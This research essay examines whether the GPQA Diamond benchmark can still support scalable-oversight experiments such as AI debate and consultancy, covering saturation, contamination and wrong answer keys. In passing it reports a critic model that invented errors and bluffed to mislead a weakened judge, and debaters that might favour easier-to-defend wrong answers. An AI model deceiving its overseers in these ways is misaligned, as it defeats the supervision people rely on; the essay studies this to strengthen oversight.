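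*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which language models argued with people for true and false claims. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive for both. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, so their existing knowledge was their main protection.

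All this depends on the strong model getting questions wrong. The 84% in the example is Gemini 1.5 Pro's actual accuracy on the closed tasks. There were five of these tasks with 128 questions each, so the model got about 100 of the 640 questions wrong. Probably more than a fifth of those errors were on GPQA, since the other tasks included school mathematics. If the model had averaged 90% on the other four tasks, its score on GPQA would have been 60%. In 2024, GPQA was valuable for this kind of experiment because strong models did badly on it.

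### Training the judge

None of the judges in these main results had been trained to judge debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a post from later in 2024, describes an experiment with trained judges. The project began with GPQA, where debate without training failed to help weaker judges. Training the judges was the obvious next step, but GPQA was too small for that.

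The project therefore switched to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and kept only the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. It trained judges on debates about 500 questions and tested them on another 1,000, far more questions than GPQA contains. The baseline was a "blind" judge trained on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates, so any advantage over it should come from the debates.

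| Trained judge | Blind | Debates between copies of the judge's base model | Debates between GPT-4o copies | GPT-4o, best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Both judges gained about six points from GPT-4o's best debates. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind one, which supports Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that their judges lacked practice. The trained GPT-3.5 judge's result is the better evidence for oversight, because that judge gained almost nothing from debates between models of its own strength. GPT-4o mini got most of its improvement from debates between copies of itself, so much of that improvement probably came from reading extra reasoning rather than from the debaters' greater knowledge.

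The benefit disappeared when the judges trained on debates between models of varying skill, presumably because they learned to ignore the debates. One commenter on the post worried that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates might do well with them partly because it was used to their style.

GPQA is small because its questions were expensive to make. Its size was not a serious problem for its makers' plan to have a few skilled people judge the debates. But neither GPQA experiment used human judges, which Kenton and colleagues and the MMLU-Pro project both list as future work. Michael concluded in the talk that models are not yet very good at judging or debating, so research on debate will probably need a lot of people.

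### GPQA scores and supervision experiments

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They investigated which safety tests make this easy, including GPQA and QuALITY as tests commonly used for scalable oversight.

To measure general capability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, where a correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

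GPQA's correlation was 77.7% and QuALITY's was 88.8%. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so GPQA and QuALITY behave like capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues also argue that many oversight methods developed on these sets tend to be ways of getting better answers, presented as oversight.

Ren and colleagues are right about the scores. A model that goes from 40% to 90% on GPQA has learned more science, but its developer has not shown that anyone can supervise it. A supervision experiment, however, uses GPQA differently. It holds the models fixed and measures how much a protocol changes a judge's accuracy, while a GPQA score measures how often a model picks the right answer. Ren and colleagues correlated only the scores with capability, not the results of supervision experiments. The correlation they found is useful for those experiments,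 because if stronger models did not score higher than weaker ones on GPQA, there would be no capability gap between debater and judge.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges' accuracy roughly followed their general capability, as Ren and colleagues would predict, but the gain from debate on closed tasks did not. The gain was negative for the weakest judge, positive for GPT-3.5 and negative again for the strongest judge.

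Ren and colleagues anticipate this reply. They write that researchers could agree to hold the model constant when they compare safety methods, but that such norms have been weak in the past. Once a test becomes popular, people start raising the score however they can, and the easiest way is to use a better model. Ren and colleagues would prefer measures designed to exclude the effect of capability.

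Khan and colleagues had already used a measure that goes some way towards this, the share of the performance gap that a protocol recovers:

(accuracy with the protocol − judge alone) / (judge with full information − judge alone).

On QuALITY, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the judge's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with full information, which means after reading the story. A better judge can't raise this figure just by knowing more of the answers, because its unaided accuracy is subtracted out. Ordinary GPQA has no text that would give a judge an expert's knowledge, so researchers would have to use the accuracy of human experts or of the strong model as the upper limit. Both are less certain than the score of someone who has read the story, and the strong model's accuracy changes with every new release.

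## What was lost when models passed the experts

The 2024 experiments had plenty of wrong answers to use because strong models still failed a large share of GPQA. Within two years, strong models gave almost none.

### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA appeared in 2023, GPT-4 with web search scored 39%. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 73% in *GPQA Diamond*, a table by the evaluation company Vals AI, slightly above the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists in late 2026 is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

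The organisations that rank models have mostly stopped relying on GPQA. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI judged it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) and suggested giving up one of the features that had made such tests convenient. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its main index because it was saturated. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

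In Vals AI's last table, from September 2026, the best model scores 95.45% and the fifth-best 93.94%, a gap of three questions. These scores give GPQA 0.97 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, where the maximum is 1. Nearly half of the 60 tests they examined were saturated.

Anyone who only wants to rank models can switch to a harder test, but supervision researchers need to know which of their experiments GPQA can still support. That depends on each experiment's design.

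### Seven mistakes

Sandwiching and open-choice protocols have lost the most, because both depend on mistakes the model makes on its own. Suppose a judge catches four of every seven mistakes a model makes on Diamond. The table shows how precisely an experiment could measure that rate at different model scores.

| Model's score | Wrong answers out of 198 | Caught by the judge | 95% interval for the judge's true catch rate |
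|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (2023) | 121 | 69 | 48% to 66% |
| 73% (2024) | 53 | 30 | 42% to 70% |
| 92% (November 2025) | 16 | 9 | 30% to 80% |
| 96.3% (late 2026) | 7 | 4 | 18% to 90% |

With only seven mistakes, the result is compatible with a judge who catches 20% of mistakes or one who catches 90%. If the official answer is wrong for some of the seven, there are even fewer real mistakes.

Comparing two protocols takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, an experiment needs roughly 95 mistakes under each protocol. A model that scores 96.3% would have to answer about 2,600 questions to make 95 mistakes. At GPQA's price of nearly $200 per question, that many questions would cost about half a million dollars.

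Easier ways to collect mistakes don't help much. Researchers could run the model ten times and get about 70 wrong answers, but most would probably come from the same few questions. They could also add the GPQA questions outside Diamond, but experts agreed less on those questions or non-experts did better on them, so the extra mistakes would be less certain to be real or easier to catch.

The few remaining mistakes are also a problem for debate. Suppose a proposer gets only seven questions wrong. If the critic in Elasky and colleagues' open protocol is a copy of that proposer, it will probably share many of those mistakes, and the judge will see two systems agreeing on a wrong answer. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks in 2026, they found that most available tests were saturated or had unreliable labels, so they settled on programming and logic problems that their debaters solved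 only 61% to 74% of the time. Even the best of these debaters would get about 257 of the 976 programming problems wrong.

Sandwiching also has a problem because the model is no longer between non-experts and experts in ability. The experts in OpenAI's comparison scored about 70%, so a chemist who marked the model's answers would probably introduce more errors than they removed. An answer key avoids this, but a non-expert can now score 96.3% by copying all the model's answers. That leaves at most 3.7 points to gain, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants beat their assistant by about ten.

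Careful supervision can even lower the score. Imagine a non-expert who corrects four of the model's seven mistakes but also wrongly overrules 5% of its 191 right answers. This person gains four questions, loses nine or ten, and ends up below 94%. With GPT-4 in 2023, the same habits would have gained 69 questions and lost four, raising the score from 39% to about 72%. In general, a supervisor who catches a share c of the mistakes and wrongly overrules a share f of the right answers improves on a model with accuracy p only if

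f < c(1 − p) / p.

If a model makes seven mistakes and the supervisor catches four of them, f must stay below about 2%. People who supervise very accurate models outside the laboratory face the same difficulty, so it is well worth studying, but 198 questions are far too few to study it properly.

### Debates with assigned sides

GPQA's other uses are ending, but it still works much better for debate with assigned sides, at least with human judges. One debater in every pair has to defend a wrong answer, so Diamond still supplies a false argument for each of its 198 questions. Physicists judging organic chemistry questions know no more about the subject than they did in 2023, while the debaters have improved greatly. The models that the NYU group was waiting for in 2023 now exist, so the experiment GPQA was meant for has become possible.

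GPQA has lost one of its advantages, though. Its non-experts got most questions wrong even when they could search the web freely. Today, anyone with a browser can ask a chatbot, and even GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models in Vals AI's table, scores 92%. Experimenters now have to keep judges away from chatbots, just as experimenters using the QuALITY stories had to keep judges off the internet. Otherwise, the direct-answer baseline rises almost to the debaters' level.

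It is also less clear what the false side of a debate represents. In 2023, GPT-4 would often have argued for a wrong answer without being able to recognize that it was wrong. A model that scores 96% can nearly always recognize this, so a judge who rejects its argument has caught it being deceptive. That is worth testing because supervision should detect deception, but it provides little evidence about whether judges can catch honest mistakes, where the model's own best answer is wrong.

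Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, make this distinction and point out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might argue as well as an opponent who defends the right one. To test whether belief makes a difference, they asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each and in reworded form, and kept the 145 on which every model's view was stable under rewording. The models debated these questions with a weaker model as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Oddly, when another model compared a debater's arguments for and against the debater's own view, it rated the arguments against that view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

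These questions have no right answers, so the result applies to GPQA only by analogy. If it does carry over, debates with assigned sides make supervision look easier than it is, because a debater argues less well for a wrong answer it was assigned and doesn't believe than for one it reached by mistake.

Training for honesty may add to the handicap. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters in their 2026 experiment with human judges. They worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit vague wording and drift towards the same position, so they required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument. Kenton and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems in their 2026 training experiment. At first it made inexplicable leaps of logic and sometimes gave itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong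 answer".

Models can't be relied on to lie this clumsily, however. In the same experiment, Kenton and colleagues told a critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, the judge was fooled, and training did not correct the behaviour. How well a model lies seems to depend on its role, the judge and what training rewards.

A debate experiment on GPQA should therefore measure how convincing the false side is. The easiest way is to also run consultancies and report the judge's accuracy separately for those in which the consultant argues for a wrong answer, as Michael and colleagues did. If judges already reject nearly every false case after hearing a single consultant, an opposing debater can add little.

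### Whether the models have seen the questions

GPQA's questions, answers and writers' explanations have been public since 2023. A model trained on them might be recalling an answer rather than working it out.

Memorisation of this kind is well documented for other tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a check in which six models had to guess missing parts of 513 MMLU questions. The check flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as probably memorised, and the rate was highest in science and mathematics. Most of the models also became less accurate when the questions were reworded.

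GPQA itself has one documented leak, which involves Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, the consortium wanted to train on practice questions from 25 standard tests, and its software selected them by looking for files labelled "train". GPQA has no separate practice set, and all its questions carry that label on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, so reworded versions of the test questions went into the training data, in English and in German translation.

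Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4, which looked like ordinary progress. Outsiders found the leak only because the consortium had published its data. The consortium then removed GPQA from its evaluation. The makers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check them for a similar leak. But Soofi S was still wrong more than half the time after seeing the questions in reworded form, so a leak does not automatically produce a score of 96%.

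Research on how models memorise is also inconclusive. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work showing evidence that larger models memorise more and forget less, but also that long training on other data can weaken or even reverse the effect of an early leak. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests with public questions do not saturate noticeably faster than private ones, but their sample included only four private tests, too few for the finding to be reassuring.

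My best guess would be worth little here, but a leak would not affect every experiment equally.

If the same model argues in both debate and consultancy, any memory of the questions helps it in both, so the comparison remains reasonably fair. A debater that remembers the question writer's explanation can repeat an expert's reasons, while one that remembers only the answer has to improvise a case for it. Leaked questions do the most harm when the judge is a model, because a judge that remembers the answer can choose it without relying on the debate.

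### Judges that know too much

Even without a leak, model judges are losing the ignorance that makes them useful. Only 14 of the 138 models in Vals AI's table score below 50% on Diamond, and most of them are old. GPT-3.5, one of the two judges that Kenton and colleagues found informative in 2024, scores 31%. Corrected for guessing, that means it knows about 7% of the answers. Among recent models, Qwen 3.8 27B scores 89% although it is small enough to run on a laptop. (The lowest score in the table, 27%, belongs to a model that used more than 17,000 tokens per test. That may reflect trouble finishing or formatting its answers rather than ignorance.)

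The same thing happens on questions that researchers choose because they are obscure. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about scientific developments that few members of the public would know. Before any debate, people were right 41% of the time, but two of the model judges were right about 85% of the time.

Experimenters can weaken a capable model instead of looking for a less capable one. Kenton and colleagues did so in 2026 by switching off their judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Switching off reasoning affects GPQA scores much more for some models than others. According to Vals AI, it lowers Grok 4 Fast's score from 85% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 86% to 80%.

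A non-expert judge has to follow the arguments without knowing much about the subject. A physicist judging a chemistry question can do that, because training in physics teaches careful reasoning without teaching much chemistry. In language models, knowledge and reasoning tend to improve together, and taking away a model's reasoning makes it worse at following arguments while leaving much of its knowledge in place. Old and small models have little enough knowledge, but many of them can't follow a technical dispute, as Gemma 7B showed in 2024. Human non-experts are therefore harder to replace on GPQA than they were when it came out.

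### Little left to train

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggests how much room for improvement debate training needs. Their judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems, and the model in training started slightly below that. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and at 72.6% when the judge assessed solutions without a critic. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, a rough upper limit.

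Debate's advantage was thus about two points, with more than ten points of improvement available. On Diamond, two points is four questions, and a model that starts at 96.3% can gain only seven more questions. Even with a weaker starting model, Diamond's 198 questions would be very few to divide between training and testing. The same problem had already led the MMLU-Pro project to move away from GPQA in 2024.

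Weakening a model can artificially create room for it to improve. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of its mathematics problems when training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the model's reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Such a limit does cause more mistakes, but many of them come from running out of space, and the model may correct these simply by learning to be brief, which is a poor substitute for learning something it did not know.

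### Experiments with yesterday's models

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of datasets for supervision research, argues that a saturated question set is still useful because experiments don't have to use the best model available. Researchers can pair a weak judge with a mid-strength model and test whether a protocol helps the judge evaluate the model's answers. They need only a trustworthy answer key and a model that is better than the judge but still makes mistakes.

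Researchers can still use GPQA to test supervision by choosing weaker models. In Vals AI's table, GPT-4o mini scores 44% and GPT-4.1 scores 65%. If GPT-4o mini judges GPT-4.1's answers, there are about 69 mistakes to catch, enough to measure the catch rate to within about 12 percentage points either way. Researchers already choose models this way for other tasks. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini as debaters, with weaker open models as judges. Neither debater was among the strongest models of late 2026, and on Diamond they would make about 28 and 34 mistakes.

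So researchers can run the experiments, but the results may not hold for stronger models. Recchia and colleagues concede that protocols tested on unsaturated sets may be more likely to generalise to future models.

On the QuALITY stories, debate between AI systems had no advantage over consultancy until GPT-4-Turbo replaced GPT-4. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in the three most capable of their five pairings of debater and judge. A protocol's failure with older models may therefore reflect the models' limits more than a flaw in the protocol.

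Successful supervision may not last either. Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, tested supervision in four games, including debate. In every game, the supervisor succeeded less often as the system it supervised became stronger.

Recchia and colleagues describe a way debate could fail only with stronger models. A model may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. If a different answer is easier to defend, the goal of winning the debate gives the model an incentive to choose that one. They expect this to happen more often on harder problems, where there may be a wider gap between what a model can judge correctly and what it can explain. An experiment with GPT-4.1 could easily miss the problem.

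The case for using old models is stronger when the goal is to learn how one generation of models might supervise the next. Kenton and colleagues think developers may supervise new models this way, and pairing two models from successive years resembles that arrangement. They also warn that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, so people supervising a much stronger AI system might fail in different ways.

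The most informative use of GPQA along these lines would be a series of experiments that keep the judge and the protocol fixed and supervise models that score 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%, to see whether the catch rate falls as the models improve. GPQA is convenient for this because few question sets have scores for so many models. But the four models would make about 99, 69, 40 and 20 mistakes, so the estimate would be least precise for the strongest model, where researchers would have to start extrapolating. Stronger models would also tend to make their mistakes on harder questions, so the catch rate could fall because the models had become more persuasive or because the questions had become harder to judge. The few questions that all four models got wrong would hardly be enough to tell which.

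## Wrong answer keys near the ceiling

Experiments on GPQA count a model's answer as a mistake whenever it differs from the answer key, even if the key is wrong. The best model of late 2026 disagrees with the key on only about seven Diamond questions, and a few wrong official answers could account for all of these disagreements.

### How many official answers are wrong

When Twitter users discussed a mistake in one of GPQA's physics questions, one of the dataset's creators replied that there were probably many more. Expert validators had agreed with the question writers on 65% of all submitted questions, or 74% after allowing for mistakes the validators admitted. From this, the creator estimated that up to 26% of the submitted questions could be bad.

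Diamond should have fewer flawed questions than the full GPQA set, because it includes only questions with strong expert agreement. Experts can still agree on a wrong answer, or reach the official answer for a bad reason. GPQA's creator therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range.

A rough calculation shows what this guess depends on. Suppose that a share β of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that each validator independently gives that wrong answer with probability m. On sound questions, each validator gives the official answer with probability g. Among the questions on which both validators agreed with the writer, the share with a wrong official answer is

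βm² / (βm² + (1 − β)g²).

Take the pessimistic 26% for β, and let validators match a wrong answer only by chance, so that m is 25%. For overall agreement to come out at 65%, g has to be 79%. The result is 3.4%, or about seven of Diamond's 198 questions. But if validators shared the writers' misconceptions often enough to make m 50%, the result would be 15%. (This ignores the questions that got in with only one validator's agreement.)

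A flawed question can still have a usable answer key. The physics question that started the discussion applied a term for quantum channels to quantum states and had a wrong coefficient. A physicist who wrote to the creator could still identify the official option as correct from the mathematical properties an answer needed.

That complicates the creator's rule of thumb, which is to treat the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling and ignore differences between models above it. A model can score above the ceiling by working out what a careless writer meant. The creator expects improvement at that level to come increasingly from predicting the writers' mistakes, which is a real skill but isn't knowledge of chemistry. This skill is awkward in a supervision experiment, because if the model gives a false answer to match the writer's mistake, the experiment counts it as right and a judge who objects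 loses a point.

The best direct estimate comes from Recchia and colleagues, who had 20 specialists, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, review Diamond for a dataset of their own. The specialists disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions, or 3.5%, and original validators had already expressed doubt about several of the seven. The true number of wrong keys could be lower, since a dispute doesn't prove the writer wrong. It could also be higher, because the specialists were reading worked solutions that led to the official answers, and errors are easier to miss that way than when solving a question from scratch. For three of the questions kept in the dataset, the specialists confirmed only that the rewritten solution added no new errors to the original.

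The models' scores provide a separate check. If the key is wrong and a model gives the true answer, the model loses a point. A model that loses only seven points can't have done this more than seven times, so any further wrong keys must be ones whose wrong answer it reproduces, by prediction or from memory. This makes some of the larger estimates hard to believe. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an audit by an independent researcher working with DeepSeek models, puts the defect rate in Diamond at 26% or more, which is at least 51 questions. If all of those had wrong keys, the best model would have to agree with at least 44 of them. The audit also counts missing parameters and transcription slips, so 26% might be defensible as a share of untidy questions. (Its summary gives two different minimum error rates for another test, 47% and 58%, which doesn't inspire confidence.)

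*Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an anonymous news summary from Daily News, describes another audit that covered GPQA and two other tests. It attributes models' stall at 92% to 93% on Diamond to broken questions. Models now score 96.3% on the original questions, so either 93% was not the ceiling or models have learned to reproduce many of the wrong answers in the key.

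### Which questions are suspect

It would help to know which of the best models' remaining mistakes are real. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, come closest to providing this. They gave 165 Diamond questions, and about 20,800 from other tests, to 114 models of very different strengths. A stronger model should be more likely to give the official answer, so they looked for questions where the opposite was true. For each question they fitted the curve

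P(model gives the official answer) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The weakest models give the official answer with probability c and an arbitrarily strong one does so with probability d. They fitted the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. A question is suspect if the second version fits better, meaning that models move away from the official answer as they improve.

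Six of the 165 questions were suspect. Two of them, about what a chemist should do before a drug-docking study and which genomics pitfalls most often cause hard-to-spot errors, depend on professional judgement. A third asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars. The key gives about 12.6, while the strong models that disagree mostly choose 3.9. An astronomer could presumably settle that one fairly quickly.

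Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check the six flagged GPQA questions, so they treated every GPQA answer as correct and counted the six as false alarms. They suspect that strong models are choosing wrong answers that GPQA's writers designed to be tempting. Response data can't distinguish this from a wrong answer key. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the method's 200 strongest flags on the other tests to be correct, but only one of the six GPQA questions ranks that high.

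Six of 165 is 3.6%, very close to the rate among Recchia and colleagues' specialists, but the two groups may not have found the same questions. The calculations below use seven wrong keys in Diamond as an illustration, which is a reasonable working figure.

### Counting mistakes with a faulty key

Suppose the answer key is wrong on seven questions, and a model answers all seven correctly but gets four others wrong. The model is marked wrong on 11 questions and scores 94.4%, although it made only four real mistakes.

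Now let a judge review those 11 answers. If the judge rejects a share c of the real mistakes and a share f of the right answers, the experiment will report a catch rate of

(4c + 7f) / 11.

| Judge | Real mistakes rejected, of 4 | Right answers rejected, of 7 | Reported catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 4 | 0 | 36% |
| Tosses a coin | 2 on average | 3.5 on average | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 4 | 7 | 100% |

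By these figures, a perfect judge does worse than a coin flip. A researcher who used them to choose between supervision methods would pick the one that made judges most suspicious.

The same seven wrong keys would have done little harm in 2023. Even if GPT-4 had given the true answer on all seven, 114 of its 121 apparent mistakes would have been real, and a perfect judge would have had a reported catch rate of 94%. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of wrong keys stays the same. With seven wrong keys, a model that never made a mistake would score 96.5%. The best actual score is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, which is consistent with the model making almost no real mistakes on Diamond, but also with all of its mistakes being real.

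### Comparing protocols with a faulty key

Debates with assigned sides are much less sensitive to wrong keys. Suppose judges side with the truth on a share A of the questions after debates and a share B after consultancies, and a share ε of the official answers are wrong. The experimenters keep two options for each question, the official answer and one other. The effect of a wrong key depends on that other option.

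If the other option is also wrong, there is no truth for the judge to side with. Judges will presumably pick the official answer about equally often under both protocols, so these questions add the same amount to both scores and nothing to the difference. The measured difference is then

(1 − ε)(A − B).

If the other option is the true answer, a judge who sides with the truth loses the point. Measured accuracy after debates is (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A), and the same goes for consultancy with B in place of A. Subtracting one from the other gives

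(1 − 2ε)(A − B).

With ε at 3.5%, the measured difference shrinks by 3.5% in the first case and 7% in the second. If debate's true advantage over consultancy is 10 points, the experiment will show 9.65 or 9.3 points. Kenton and colleagues (2024) picked the other option at random from three, so when the key is wrong, the true answer is in the pair a third of the time. The difference then shrinks by about 4.7% overall.

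This is much smaller than ordinary sampling error. If judges score 84% after 198 debates and 74% after 198 consultancies, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus eight points. Even if 26% of the keys were wrong, a true advantage of 10 points would still be measured as between 4.8 and 7.4.

The calculation assumes that judges are as good at finding the truth on wrongly keyed questions as on the others. This assumption might fail if a debater has memorised the writer's explanation and can make the wrong answer sound expert. But with so few questions involved, only an extreme effect would change the result. A faulty key can therefore ruin a measurement of how many mistakes a judge catches while barely affecting a comparison of debate with consultancy on the same 198 questions.

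### Humanity's Last Exam

The obvious way to get more mistakes is to ask harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, after screening out those that leading models of the time could answer.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The organisers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

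In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. For the other 689, they could not establish whether the question and answer were sound. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The table shows how models did on the text-only questions before and after the revisions.

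| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Questions with a changed problem or answer, original | The same questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The scores also show roughly what share of questions needed a new problem or answer. Only changes to those questions can affect a model's score, so its gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the exam. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 on the changed questions, which makes the share about 26%. The gains for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 give the same figure.

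Screening against models probably made this worse. A model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question appears to fail it, so the question passes the screen. Suppose that a share ε of the submitted questions have wrong keys, that models appear to fail all of these, and that they correctly answer a share s of the rest. The share of wrong keys among the accepted questions is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)(1 − s)).

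Whenever researchers select the questions that strong models miss, they also select the questions with wrong keys. If 5% of the initial questions have wrong keys and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones, 21% of the accepted questions will have wrong keys. The same effect produced the four real mistakes among 11 on Diamond.

The repaired scores fit this explanation. All the models in the table did better on the changed questions than on the repaired exam as a whole, as one would expect if some fairly easy questions had been included only because their keys were wrong. The repairs could also have favored the models, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers as supporting evidence when they looked for errors and proposed repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a key revised with the help of models will tend to agree with models.

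Models can still make real mistakes on GPQA questions after the answer key is corrected. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. They kept 79 questions, corrected the answers to 14 of them, and gave all 79 to three leading models. The models got 83 of the 237 final answers wrong, more than ten times as many mistakes as the best model makes on all of GPQA Diamond.

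In their experiment, they also asked other models to find errors in the solutions, sometimes giving the models the right answer and describing it as known to be correct. Having the answer raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) from 64% to 80%. But the extra detections came from solutions with a wrong final answer. Knowing the answer did not help when a solution reached it through faulty reasoning.

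In a second test, seven of these supervisors saw false answers that Yeadon and colleagues had labelled as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the supervisors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of those new flags, they placed the supposed error at a correct step in the reasoning.

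### FrontierMath

Errors occur even in mathematics, which ought to be easier to get right. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems, written by mathematicians and sorted into four tiers, with research-level problems in the fourth. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A full human review followed. The June change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. These errors may not all have been fatal, but expert reviewers had evidently missed many of them.

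The corrections raised scores but barely changed the ranking of models, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. The errors in the answer key therefore mattered little for finding the best model, but they would have badly misled anyone using the models' "mistakes" to test a judge.

QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, after the answer key was corrected. The tier has 41 private problems, so the model missed one.

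Recchia and colleagues' 3.5% for Diamond is less likely to be far too low than FrontierMath's estimate was, although both come from experts reading other people's solutions. Models used to fail most FrontierMath problems, so a wrong key was hard to tell apart from a hard problem. On Diamond, the best models give the official answer 96% of the time. Unless they share the question writers' misconceptions or have memorised the key, this is independent support for nearly every answer in it. Saturation makes Diamond useless for counting mistakes, but it also gives people who run debates with assigned sides more reason to trust the key.

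### Repairing the key

The simplest fix is to drop the disputed questions, as Recchia and colleagues did, leaving 191. In the illustration above, if the seven they dropped were exactly the wrongly keyed ones, the model's score would rise to 97.9% and its four remaining mistakes would all be real. Dropping wrongly keyed questions removes the bias from the catch rate but leaves even fewer mistakes to measure it with.

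If researchers drop every question on which strong models disagree with the key, the model in the illustration loses its four real mistakes along with the seven answers wrongly marked as mistakes, and scores 100%. Changing the key to the models' answer is worse, because a judge who correctly spots a mistake then loses a point for it. The questions most at risk of being dropped or given a wrong key are those on which several strong models confidently choose the same wrong answer, and these are the questions a supervision experiment most needs.

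Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 both to answer their questions and to judge which flagged labels were really wrong. Leaving out its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspect questions, but as they point out, this does not rule out a bias that all the models share. They recommend using the ranking only to decide which questions people should review first, which does save work. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a similar method that flagged questions in nine tests for experts to check. At best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

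A fairer way to correct an answer key is to have specialists decide the disputed questions without knowing which answer is official and which is the model's. Yeadon and colleagues did something similar to settle disagreements between their physicists and a pair of AI reviewers. The lead author made the final decisions without knowing who or what had proposed each label, although other models also gave advice. The physicists and the AI reviewers had agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96% of the solutions, but they had agreed on whether the solution contained an error in only 79%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time. Specialists can therefore correct a key of final answers much more reliably than they can produce a key of reasoning errors.

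Having two specialists review 11 disputed Diamond questions, each spending two hours per question, would cost only about $4,400 at GPQA's rate of nearly $100 an hour. They should also check a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree. Otherwise the review can only change the key in the model's favour, and will miss any wrong answer that both the model and the question writer gave.

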